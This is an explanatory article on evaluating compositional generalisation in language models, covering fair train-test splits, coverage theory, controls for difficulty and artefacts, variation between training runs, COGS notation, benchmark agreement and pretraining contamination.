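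Anyone who calls a split fair should state the assumption that makes it fair. A model that fails may only lack that assumption, and it is then open to question whether the model should have it. Success is easier to interpret. If the training data don't determine the rule, a model that solves the split must have relied on something else, either a useful assumption or knowledge from pretraining.

### What a learner can reach by swapping

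Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, start from a weaker learner. It has no tree and no intermediate labels. All it can do is notice that two pieces of input behave alike and swap one for the other. Suppose it trains on these facts:

| | Birthplace | Job | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's mother | Leeds | baker | |
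| Bob's aunt | Leeds | ? | |
| Dan's boss | | ? | 61 |

"Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" share only one context in the training data, birthplace, and the answer is the same for both. The learner can therefore substitute one phrase for the other and predict that Bob's aunt is a baker, like Ann's mother. It can't predict the job of Dan's boss, because "Dan's boss" shares no context with any other phrase.

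In general, let *a* and *a′* be two pieces that can fill the same positions in an input, and let *C*(*a*, *a′*) be the contexts that occur with both of them in training. The pieces are functionally *k*-equivalent if

$$|C(a,a')| \ge k \quad \text{and} \quad f(a,c) = f(a',c) \ \text{ for every } c \in C(a,a')$$

where *f* gives the correct answer. "Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" are 1-equivalent. They would be 2-equivalent if the training data also gave the same age for both, and not equivalent at all if it gave different ages.

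The substitution graph has a point for every possible input and a line between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent pieces. The *k*-coverage of a training set consists of every input that can be reached from a training example by following these lines. It depends only on the data, so an evaluator can compute it before training any model.

The number *k* matters because two inputs can match in one context and still differ in others, just as two different people can both come from Leeds. The quantifier grid discussed earlier illustrates this if each problem is treated as a quantifier plus a replacement. When "some" is the only quantifier that occurs with every replacement, "dogs → animals" and "small dogs → dogs" share only that context, so extending either to "no" depends on a single observation. The extra pair of quantifiers that let BERT solve the task raised the number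 of shared contexts to three.

### Two-step lookups in GPT-2

To test whether coverage predicts what networks learn, Chang and colleagues made a task with two steps. The input is three tokens, and the answer is

$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2),\, x_3)$$

Both functions are random lookup tables over 50 tokens, so the model can't use arithmetic, symmetry or word meaning to fill in a missing entry. Chang and colleagues made 70% of each table available for training, which allows about 61,000 different inputs, and sampled 10,000 of them. They trained a GPT-2 network with 96 million parameters from scratch on these examples, which contained only the three inputs and the final answer.

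Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of supporting contexts, measured as the largest *k* for which a test input was still covered. The model learned well-supported inputs early, but accuracy on inputs with little support still lagged after up to 50,000 passes through the data. On inputs that were not covered, accuracy stayed near the 1 in 50 expected from guessing.

No learner could have done better on inputs outside coverage, because each requires at least one table entry that never occurred in training, and the entries are random. The result on these inputs is therefore a useful check on the set-up, but it doesn't show that networks can never generalise beyond coverage.

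The effect of *k* is more informative, although it need not reflect a weakness in the model. Two random pairs of first tokens lead to the same middle value 1 time in 50. If they lead to different middle values, they still give the same answer in a given context 1 time in 50. So if two pairs agree in one shared context, the probability that they really are equivalent is

$$\frac{1/50}{1/50 + (49/50)(1/50)} \approx 0.51$$

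After agreement in two contexts, it is 0.98. Even an ideal learner would have reason to distrust a single match. With 5,000 training examples, every new combination was already in 1-coverage, but GPT-2 needed about 20,000 examples to master the task.

Chang and colleagues also proved that a learner relying on swapping needs a number of examples that grows roughly as *n*<sup>c</sup>, where *n* is the number of tokens and *c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*. The exponent is 2 for *k* = 1 and 2.25 for *k* = 2. They measured an exponent of 2.26 for the 96-million-parameter network, which means that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the necessary data by almost five. The exponent changed little with network size, staying between 2.13 and 2.28 for networks of 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

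The network's internal states also fit this explanation. When two pairs of first tokens had the same middle value, GPT-2 represented them with similar vectors, which formed clusters. The clusters were tighter for inputs with more supporting contexts, and inputs outside coverage formed none. When Chang and colleagues replaced the internal state for one pair with that for another, the model's answer tended to change accordingly, so the clusters help produce the answers.

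### When one input acts through two paths

Swapping works poorly if the same token affects the answer in two ways. In another version of the task, the second token goes into the first function and also directly into the second. In the family example, suppose that Ann's mother and Bob's aunt are the same person, but the answer has to repeat the relation, as in "the mother is a baker". Then "Ann's mother" can't be swapped for "Bob's aunt", only for another phrase for her that uses "mother", such as "Ann's sister's mother".

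GPT-2 failed to master this version in the standard training time, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs. A network with 1.5 billion parameters and Mamba, a different architecture, didn't solve it either. After 36,000 passes through the data, GPT-2 reached 96%, but its internal states still grouped inputs by the combination of middle value and second token rather than by middle value alone, so the model had learned many special cases when one general step would have been enough.

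Writing out the middle value before the answer gives the model the kind of intermediate label that the storing learner requires, and it helped in part. In a three-step task without double paths, it lowered the measured exponent from 2.58 to 1.76. With a double path, accuracy improved but remained imperfect after training that was enough for the ordinary two-step task. Knowing the middle value still doesn't show that pairs with different second tokens should share a representation.

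Chang and colleagues name two ways a learner can go beyond coverage. It can use a general property of a function, such as the order of its inputs not mattering, or it can reuse one operation at several steps. They deliberately excluded both from their experiments. Comparing dates allows an operation to be reused, because the rule for breaking a tie is the same for months, days and hours.

### Which of Jamp's splits are fair

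The training data in Sugimoto and colleagues' time-format split clearly lack information needed to determine one rule. In FORMAT_HARD, models train only on dates with a single unit, so no training problem shows how to compare two dates when the later year has the earlier month, as with May 2012 and March 2015. A model that learned about dates from Jamp alone couldn't know that the year takes precedence, so its low accuracy on longer dates would be weak evidence about its ability to learn rules.

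The two-unit dates in FORMAT_EASY supply the missing rankings, but they are enough only for a learner that reuses the same comparison step. Such a learner compares year and month, then treats the result like that of any larger unit when it compares the days. A learner with a separate table for every date format would have no entries for full dates. Full dates also fall outside strict coverage, since none occur in training.

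The tense-fragment split is harder to judge. A learner could work out the problems that mix "before" and "after" if the training data show that one is the reverse of the other. But training on "is stating" with "now" doesn't show what "was visiting" implies about the present, unless another fragment does. Some of the large gap on this split may therefore be due to information missing from the training set.

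The time-span split would be unfair if full dates were the only format, because two random full dates almost never fall on the same day. Jamp fills its templates at random, so two problems rarely share an exact context, and an evaluator measuring coverage has to describe contexts more coarsely, for example by the order of the two dates in each unit. When two full dates fall in different years, the order of their hours doesn't affect the answer. A learner that relied on swapping would see the same answer for an earlier hour and a later one in many contexts, treat the two as equivalent, and get close dates wrong. A second shared context makes a false match unlikely in the lookup task, but here more examples with distant dates would only strengthen the false match.

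The shorter formats include enough ties to teach each tie-break separately, so the time-span split is fair for a learner that applies one comparison procedure to all formats, but not for one that learns each format separately. It is also unfair by the strict standard of Geiger and colleagues, because Jamp labels only the final answer and not the comparison at each unit.

BERT-large's small gap on close dates is more informative than BERT-base's larger one, because BERT-base's errors are consistent with every full date it was trained on. A fairer split would also include close dates in the year-month-day and month-day-hour formats in training, and hold them out only for full dates. The model would then be trained on examples with two ties in a row and tested on examples with three.

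## Controls that separate novelty from other causes of error

Even on a fair split, a model may do worse on unseen problems than on seen ones for reasons other than novelty. For example, the unseen problems may be inherently harder, or the gap may come from chance variation in training and disappear when the evaluator retrains the model.

### Difficulty and the two-by-two design

In Jamp's time-span split, the unseen dates are also the close ones, and Sugimoto and colleagues themselves consider close dates harder to order. Their gap therefore mixes difficulty with novelty. To separate the two, an evaluator can train a second model on both kinds of date and give both models the same test. The numbers in this example are invented:

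| Training dates | Accuracy on distant dates | Accuracy on close dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant only | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| Distant and close | 90% | 82% | 8 points |

Close dates are new to the first model but not to the second, which still does 8 points worse on them. Those 8 points measure difficulty, and the rest of the first model's gap is due to novelty:

$$(92 - 70) - (90 - 82) = 14$$

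Of these 14 points, 12 come from the first model's lower accuracy on close dates (70% against 82%). The other 2 come from its higher accuracy on distant dates, probably because it trained on more of them. An evaluator who only wants to know how much leaving close dates out of training lowers accuracy on them should report 12 points.

The calculation assumes that difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. This assumption is doubtful near 100% or near chance, where scores have little room to move. The design also can't show whether novelty lowers scores because the model failed to learn the rule or because the split is unfair.

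Sugimoto and colleagues trained models on both close and distant dates, so separate results for each would fill in the second row. The propositional logic experiment by Langedijk and colleagues has both rows. Their models solved nearly all the test formulas after training on every pattern, so difficulty can't explain the transformers' failures.

Human accuracy is a poor substitute for the second row. In *Assessing the Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models*, Yanaka and Mineshima (2021) tested BERT models on Japanese garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards an interpretation they later have to revise. Some structures make these sentences easier for people but didn't help the models in the same way.

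### Reversed splits and equal training sets

An evaluator can also reverse the split by training on close dates and testing on distant ones. If close dates are just harder, the model trained on them should do well on distant dates. If it does badly, it may have learned a shortcut, such as comparing only the hours, which decide the order of most close full dates. Yanaka and colleagues included this kind of reversal when they trained BERT only on deeply nested sentences. BERT then failed on simple sentences, and their difficulty can't explain that failure.

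Unseen problems are sometimes easier than familiar ones. *Panini* (2026), which concerns a grammar for robot designs, tests a model on sequences of geometric transformations. The model's average error was 0.061 on familiar kinds of sequence and 0.012 on held-out kinds, and the held-out error was lower in all five training runs. Length doesn't explain the difference, because among four-step sequences the error was 14 times higher on the familiar kinds. The likely cause is that rotations are harder to learn than the other transformations, and the held-out set had none. Without the error on familiar kinds for comparison, the low held-out error could have been mistaken for excellent generalisation.

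The training sets in a two-by-two design should also be equal in size, since removing combinations usually leaves less data. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), image generators did worse on unseen combinations when the training set was smaller, and also when more combinations were missing from it. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a wider variety of combinations helped more than additional examples of the same ones when the number of images was fixed. If the same is true of text, matching the number of examples isn't enough, and the comparison model's training set should also omit some combinations that have no bearing on the test.

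Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of computer programs. For some of the test programs, the training set included other programs that did the same job. Accuracy rose substantially on test programs with these counterparts, but only slightly on those without. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because the training set stayed the same size.

Their result also means that a small gap can be misleading, because a held-out problem may be new only in form. Scores can depend heavily on how strictly the evaluator defines "the same". In a separate task with sequences of string operations, Pruthi and colleagues first kept two sequences on the same side of the split if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. Models that wrote only the final answer scored 4% on the test. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, such models scored 84%.

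### Artefacts

An artefact that links a feature to the label can hide an accuracy gap between seen and unseen combinations if it holds in both training and test data. If it holds only in training, it can create a gap, because a model that relies on it gets unseen problems wrong. Evaluators should therefore balance the labels for each value of each feature, not just across the whole dataset.

A hypothesis-only baseline is a model that sees the hypothesis but not the premise. With three equally common labels, it should get a third of the answers right by chance. A higher score means that the model can predict some labels from the hypothesis alone.

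In one Jamp template, the premise and hypothesis each say that someone achieved a goal within some number of years, and the hypothesis alone can help a model guess the answer. If both numbers are drawn at random from one to nine, "within nine years" always follows from the premise, while "within one year" follows only if the premise also says one year. Jamp contains equally many entailment and neutral problems for this template, so guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. A model could instead ignore the premise, answer "entailment" for hypotheses of six years or more and "neutral" otherwise, and be right 75% of the time. To remove this shortcut, the evaluator could make the premise's interval longer than the hypothesis's in half the problems for each hypothesis. For "within nine years", this would require premises of more than nine years.

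Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistical test for artefacts in single words. They start from the assumption that no word should reveal the label by itself. With three balanced labels, each label should then accompany a given word about a third of the time. If the word occurs *n* times and a label accompanies it in a share *p̂* of those cases, the test statistic is

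$$z = \frac{\hat p - \tfrac13}{\sqrt{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23 \,/\, n}}$$

A large *z* means chance is an unlikely explanation for the link. But a dataset has thousands of words, and some will have a large *z* by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of words tested. For SNLI they divide 0.01 by 28,000, so a word counts as an artefact only if *z* is above about 4.96. To pass this threshold, a word that occurs 100 times has to appear with one label about 57% of the time, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

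Many words in SNLI passed it, including common ones with slight leanings, such as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). These leanings affected a model fine-tuned on SNLI. Gardner and colleagues gave it single-word inputs and compared the 50 words most strongly linked to each label with the 50 least linked. On average, the model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the strongly linked words. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in full sentences could be different.

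Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove an artefact. Suppose a task has two labels, and its writers discard one in ten of the problems that pair a certain word with the first label. Under Gardner and colleagues' model, the word will appear with the second label 1/(2 − 0.1) = 52.6% of the time, however many problems the writers produce. At the SNLI threshold, the test would detect this bias after about 8,900 occurrences of the word.

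Sugimoto and colleagues used the test while generating Jamp, and changed words and templates that failed it. Only one word, the Japanese past-tense form *ita*, remained slightly above the threshold. In an earlier English dataset of temporal inferences, many words were above it.

The test can miss shortcuts that involve more than one word or depend on where a word occurs. In the template above, "nine" reveals the label only when it is in the hypothesis, and it may occur elsewhere with every label. Evaluators should also repeat their checks on the data left after removing the held-out combinations, because the removal can create a shortcut, as it did for deleted adjectives in the smallest training set of the monotonicity grid.

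### Variation between training runs

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which a number called the seed determines. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. They then tested each model on new MultiNLI problems and on HANS, a dataset that defeats shortcuts such as answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The HANS rows below are for problems in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis:

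| Test | Example | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | ordinary problems | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 points |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| HANS, prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
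| HANS, passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

All 100 models would have looked equally good on an ordinary test. With a standard deviation of 17 points, an average over five runs has a standard error of 7.6 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of nearly 11 points. An evaluator who trained two architectures five times each could easily mistake random variation between runs for a better design.

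An average can also hide distinct groups of runs, in which case the individual scores are more informative. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that models using syntax and models relying on word overlap had settled into separate regions of the loss landscape, the surface that relates a network's weights to its error.

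In 2018, Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks on lookup tables. Most failed on new compositions, but a small number generalised well. McCoy and colleagues mention these results as similar to their own on HANS, which isn't a held-out-combination test.

Recent experiments show smaller but still important variation between training runs. *Sherpa* (2026) trained its standard model three times and found a standard deviation of 1.6 points on in-distribution problems and 2.6 on out-of-distribution ones. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), accuracy with a single seed seemed to plateau over part of the range of supervision tested, but the plateau disappeared when results were averaged over three seeds. Two of the 24 runs failed to learn to combine steps, despite low training error and high confidence in their answers.

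*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats repeated training as the control condition for every other comparison. Its results varied between training runs by about twice the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. To measure the generalisation gap, an evaluator should calculate it within each run and then look at how it varies across runs.

Picking the best run on ordinary validation data doesn't solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of BERT-base on a paraphrase-recognition task. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the in-distribution test set. The McCoy results give even less reason to expect this selection to help on unseen combinations.

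### Choosing when to stop training

The same applies to choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in training. Developers often use early stopping, which ends training once the score on validation data stops improving. If that data is in-distribution, the score can reach 100% long before the model has finished learning to generalise.

In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that training settings can greatly change accuracy on the COGS benchmark (Kim and Linzen, 2020). In COGS, a model translates English sentences into logical formulas, and the test sentences put familiar words and phrases into new grammatical roles or nest them more deeply than in training. Kim and Linzen had reported 35% accuracy for a transformer. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code, accuracy rose to 65%. With early stopping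 on, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy to 2.5%.

They reached 81% with further changes, including the relative scale of the numbers that represent words and positions. Models with different scales all scored 100% on in-distribution COGS problems, but their accuracy on the generalisation test ranged from 62% to 80%. Similar changes had very different effects on other datasets:

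| Test | Earlier transformer | Best transformer of Csordás and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG (instructions for editing lists), longer instructions | 50% | 85% |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72% | 96% |
| CFQ, maximum compound divergence | 19% | 20% |

Poor training choices explained much of the failure on COGS but almost none of the failure on CFQ. The models were small transformers trained from scratch, and the results are now of historical interest as evidence of what models can do. But anyone who trains a model on a restricted set of combinations can still mistake the effects of poor training choices for an inability to handle new combinations.

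Using a different measure on the validation data can also mislead. On CFQ's generalisation test, the loss (the error that training minimises) rose while accuracy was also rising. The model was getting more answers right, but the loss on its remaining mistakes grew enough to outweigh the improvement. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have chosen a less accurate model.

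Csordás and colleagues recommend a validation set that requires generalisation. They had no such set for COGS, so they compared training choices on the test problems, which may have made their best scores slightly too high. To avoid this, an evaluator can hold out two groups of combinations and use one for development and the other for the final test. *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* (2026) uses an image-caption dataset whose training, validation and test sets share no combinations.

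### Notation and scoring on COGS

Even models designed for COGS scored at or near zero on some of its tests. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) traced much of this failure to the way COGS formulas are written. The formula for "Mia ate a cake" includes *cake(x_3)*, where 3 is the position of "cake" in the sentence, counting from zero. The scoring requires exactly this number, although any other number, used consistently, would express the same meaning.

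The model also has to write the "x" and the underscore as separate symbols before each number. Wu and colleagues deleted both symbols, which left the meaning of every formula unchanged. The deletion raised a transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on names that appeared in object position in the test but only in isolation during training.

The position numbers in COGS formulas cause more errors in deeply nested sentences. COGS trains models on up to two levels of nesting and tests them on three to twelve. The test sentences are also longer, so their formulas contain position numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples, which added the high numbers without deeper nesting. Accuracy then rose well above the best published results, so the earlier errors came largely from length and unfamiliar numbers.

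The hardest test concerns phrases that modify a noun. In training they occur only with objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and in the test they occur with subjects, as in "The cake on the plate burned". Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data:

| Training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some objects moved to the front, and "um" inserted in some sentences | 8.7% | 20.5% |
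| Phrases such as "painting the spaceship" added after subjects and objects | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same phrases, written with a symbol already used for "on the plate" | 88.7% | 82.7% |

The first addition mainly changes which position numbers go with the modifying phrases. The other two also show the model that subjects can have modifiers, which it couldn't have learned from the original data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original test may be unfair for this reason. The large improvements in the last two rows therefore reflect both the notation and the additional evidence about the rule.

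ReCOGS, a revised version of the COGS benchmark, uses random numbers for the variables and scores a formula's meaning instead of its exact wording. A formula counts as correct if consistently renaming its variables gives the expected formula, with the parts in any order. For example, *table(46) AND sturdy(46)* matches *table(1) AND sturdy(1)*, but *table(46) AND sturdy(7)* does not, because its two variables could refer to different things.

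ReCOGS is still hard, with the LSTM scoring 13.4% and the transformer 4.5% on the test with modified subjects. Both models did better overall when Wu and colleagues restored COGS's link between variable numbers and word positions, so COGS's notation had made some problems easier and others harder.

Simplifying a notation can change what it expresses. Other researchers removed the variables from COGS and obtained much higher scores, but Wu and colleagues point out that the new formulas lose part of the meaning. "A zebra needs to walk" becomes a formula that means "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", which could involve two zebras. An evaluator has to check that both formats distinguish the same meanings before concluding that a change of format has revealed a hidden ability.

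### Whether benchmarks agree

Benchmarks that measure the ability to combine known parts should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes tested this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), using six types of model and 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two splits rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

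Agreement between different splits averaged 0.22, which means that two splits ordered about 9 of the 15 pairs of models the same way, compared with 7.5 expected by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold Sun and colleagues set for high agreement. When they compared a split with itself across different training runs, agreement averaged 0.76, so variation between runs explains only part of the disagreement between splits.

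The pretrained models T5 and BART scored 83% and 79% on the COGS generalisation test, but 95% and 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" split, so testing them only on COGS would make them look nearly equal.

The source of the sentences mattered at least as much as how they were split. Agreement averaged 0.38 between different splits of the same dataset and 0.32 between the same kind of split on different datasets. For tests of longer inputs or outputs, agreement across datasets averaged only 0.16. Splits of datasets written by people agreed more with each other (0.54) than splits of generated datasets did (0.22).

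Some of the highest agreement was between a random split and a compositional one. For example, GeoQuery's random split ranked the models much as Spider's compositional splits did. This suggests that the rankings partly reflect how well each model translates questions into queries on any split. With only six types of model, a single value of τ is imprecise, but the low average τ over 153 pairs is good evidence that a high score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the score on another. Pruthi and colleagues likewise attribute many of the field's inconsistent findings to researchers' ad hoc choice of splits.

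### A checklist for evaluators

- Train a comparison model on both seen and unseen kinds of problem, and subtract its gap.
- Match the training sets in size and, where possible, in number of distinct combinations.
- Run the reversed split.
- Check that the held-out problems are new in substance as well as in form.
- After removing the held-out combinations, check the balance of labels, run a hypothesis-only baseline and test single words for artefacts.
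- Train each model at least five times, and more if the runs disagree. Report every run.
- Choose checkpoints and settings by accuracy on a separate group of held-out combinations.
- Accept every answer with the right meaning, and try a second output format.
- Repeat the test on another dataset before drawing conclusions about a general ability.

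## Combinations the model may have met in pretraining

An evaluator can remove "jump twice" from the fine-tuning data but not from the large amount of web text a model was pretrained on. The pretrained model T5 scored close to perfect on SCAN's "jump" split, but "jump twice" is an ordinary English phrase, and T5's pretraining data probably contained many phrases like it. *P*<sub>train</sub>(*a*, *b*) = 0 then holds for the fine-tuning data but probably not for all the data the model learned from.

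Pretraining can expose a model to part of a test example or to all of it. T5's pretraining text may contain "jump twice" many times without pairing it with the output JUMP JUMP, while a newer model's may include the SCAN files, with answers. Anyone can search T5's pretraining text, a web collection called C4, because it is public. But developers rarely release their training corpora, as Yu, Kaur and colleagues point out in *Skill-Mix* (2023), so the evaluator of a closed model usually has nothing to search.

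### Replacing the held-out words

In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) tried to measure how much this exposure inflates scores. They used COGS, the benchmark in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. Its training set might contain "hedgehog" once, as a subject, while the test set uses it as an object. The pretraining corpus C4 almost certainly contains the word in both roles.

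Kim and colleagues replaced 21 such words, in the sentences and in the formulas, in two ways:

- Invented strings, such as "bahufowu". A search confirmed that the strings didn't occur in C4. T5 reads them as sequences of familiar fragments.
- New tokens, which they added to T5's vocabulary after pretraining. Each had a new embedding, the vector that represents a token inside the network.

They also wrote a control test with new sentences that keep the replaced words in the role they had in training. The table gives T5-base's mean accuracy over five runs. The first column also includes problems with new structures, such as deeper nesting.

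| Held-out words | Whole generalisation test | Word in a new role | Word in its training role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New embeddings, random starting values | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New embeddings, average of existing ones | 6% | 7% | 38% |

Kim and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated T5's ability to generalise, by 14 to 19 points based on the strings and by about 51 points based on the embeddings.

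### Whether the new words are harder in themselves

With the invented strings in the last column, however, every problem was harder, but T5 did not do measurably worse on words in a new role than on words in their training role. T5 evidently benefits from knowing a word well, but this result doesn't show that it had relied on seeing "hedgehog" as an object. Knowing from pretraining that "hedgehog" is a noun might have been enough.

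With new embeddings, the new role did add 31 to 43 points of difficulty, but lost exposure can't explain all of this either. Kim and colleagues also trained a smaller T5 on COGS without pretraining, so it had no exposure to lose. It scored 75% with new embeddings, while the fully pretrained version scored 28%. Pretraining probably tunes a network to vectors arranged in a particular way, and a single training sentence isn't enough to fit a new vector into that arrangement. The 51 points therefore combine the effect of exposure with harm from the new embeddings themselves, in unknown proportions.

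The trend between those two extremes is irregular. Accuracy fell to 52% with 50 million tokens of pretraining, rose to 79% with 100 million, and was 72% with a billion. The fully pretrained model was also pretrained on a different corpus from the others, so the claim that more pretraining does more harm depends heavily on one model.

Sun and colleagues repeated the word replacement and confirmed that performance drops sharply for pretrained models but not for models without pretraining. "Hedgehog" and "bahufowu" are equally arbitrary to a model without pretraining, so this result also can't show whether pretrained models do worse because they lose the benefit of exposure during pretraining or because the made-up words are strange to them.

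A better comparison would first make the invented words familiar to the model. *COGS* (2020), the benchmark's original paper, found that all three models did significantly better on familiar words in new roles when trained on 100 examples of each word instead of one. An evaluator could add examples of "bahufowu" as a subject until the model handles it in that role as accurately as it handles real words, and then test it as an object.

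Invented words also suit only some splits. In the quantifier grid, the held-out combination might be "no" with the deletion of an adjective. Inventing a noun doesn't make that combination any less familiar to the model, and if "no" is replaced with an invented word, the model has to learn the word's meaning entirely from the fine-tuning data.

### Training from scratch and random functions

The surest remedy is to control the pretraining as well. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, pretrained small transformers on 67 million generated examples. One operation replaced every symbol in a string according to a fixed table, and another moved the first symbol to the end. Problems in the main training data applied the same operation twice, while the held-out problems applied each operation once. This let Ni and colleagues vary the share of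 the held-out kind in pretraining and test the effect of reinforcement learning afterwards. Reinforcement learning helped on held-out problems only when they overlapped substantially with what the model had learned in pretraining.

Their mathematical argument shows why a little unseen exposure can matter so much. Let *Q* be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly before reinforcement learning, and let *a* be the factor by which the training raises the weight of correct answers. The ideal result of the training is then a success rate of

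$$\frac{aQ}{1 - Q + aQ}$$

If *a* is 100, a model that starts at 1% ends at about 50%, while one that starts at 0.001% ends at 0.1%. Both models look equally incapable at the start to an evaluator who tries each problem a few times. But the formula treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out what a network learns on one prompt and applies to another, which is what a held-out combination tests.

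*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar limit for questions that chain several facts about a person. GPT-2 models learned to chain facts about people who had appeared in such combinations during pretraining, but never about people who had not. Controlling pretraining this closely meant using small models and artificial text. The paper leaves open whether models would learn the same skill incidentally from natural documents, which often mention related facts together.

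Random functions take less work, and an evaluator can use them on a model that someone else has pretrained. Chang and colleagues' lookup tables are one example. There are about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> tables that replace each of the 26 letters with another, so a freshly drawn one is new to any model. But these functions have no meaning, so a model's success with them is weak evidence about how it handles quantifiers or dates. Only the tables are new, since a pretrained model has seen many cases in code and mathematics of one function applied to the output of another. The test can show that the model chains functions it has just learned, but not that it learned how to chain them from the evaluator's data.

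### Searching the training data

For a few open models, an evaluator can search the training data for the held-out material. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same task as a test problem in different words or code. They converted all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data into vectors, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches to each test problem were duplicates. The conversion alone took about two days on eight H100 processors.

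A search found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of a set of CodeForces competition problems. Developers usually filter their data by looking for shared strings of text, but the best such filter removed only 6.5% of these duplicates.

Training on duplicates of some benchmark problems also improved accuracy on problems whose duplicates were not in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, roughly their natural rate, accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed accuracy. So an evaluator who removes every duplicate of the test problems may still be measuring practice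 on the benchmark's format. The gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, but Olmo 3 scored near chance on the one related to MuSR, so a real improvement there could be hard to see.

A search can prove that a combination occurred in the pretraining data, but it is much harder to show that one did not. If a combination occurs in 100 documents, a random 1% sample of the data misses all of them 37% of the time. The judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other. Some combinations are also hard to search for. A parser can find "hedgehog" as a grammatical object, but no simple search finds every passage in which a reader has to compare two dates down to the hour.

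When researchers cannot access the pretraining corpus, they use a substitute. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues study models that match images with captions. They sort test items into seen and unseen by their overlap with COCO, a public collection of captioned images. A pairing absent from the substitute may still be in the actual pretraining data.

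Researchers can also test a model before training it further. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and holds out solutions of the form A/B + C. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled the base model with up to 512 times the training budget. It wrote expressions of this form, but very rarely for the puzzles that needed them. The form was therefore not new to the model, but the model lacked the ability to tell when to use it. A later improvement in that ability is good evidence that the training contributed something.

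### The counting argument of Skill-Mix

Skill-Mix, by Yu and colleagues, has too many possible combinations for any corpus to cover. It gives a model a topic, such as sewing, and *k* randomly drawn skills, such as metaphor or red herring. The model has to write a short text on the topic that illustrates all *k* skills. The strictest version has 84 skills and 100 topics, which makes about 3 billion combinations of five skills and a topic.

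Let *p*<sub>s</sub> be the average share of texts that show a given skill, *p*<sub>t</sub> the average share on a given topic, and *L* the number of texts in the corpus. If skills occur independently, the corpus contains about *p*<sub>s</sub><sup>k</sup>*p*<sub>t</sub>*L* texts for each combination, so at most that share of the combinations can occur in it. If the model succeeds on a share α<sub>k</sub> of combinations, then

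$$\text{share of successes that are new} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{p_s^{\,k}\, p_t\, L}{\alpha_k}$$

From RedPajama, an open corpus, Yu and colleagues estimated that *p*<sub>s</sub> is at most 0.0144, *p*<sub>t</sub> at most 0.0022 and *L* at most 50 billion. With GPT-4's scores, this gives:

| Skills | Combinations that could be in the corpus | GPT-4's success rate | Successes that must be new |
|---|---|---|---|
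| 4 | no useful limit | 48% | none guaranteed |
| 5 | 7% | 12% | over 40% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 8% | about 99% |

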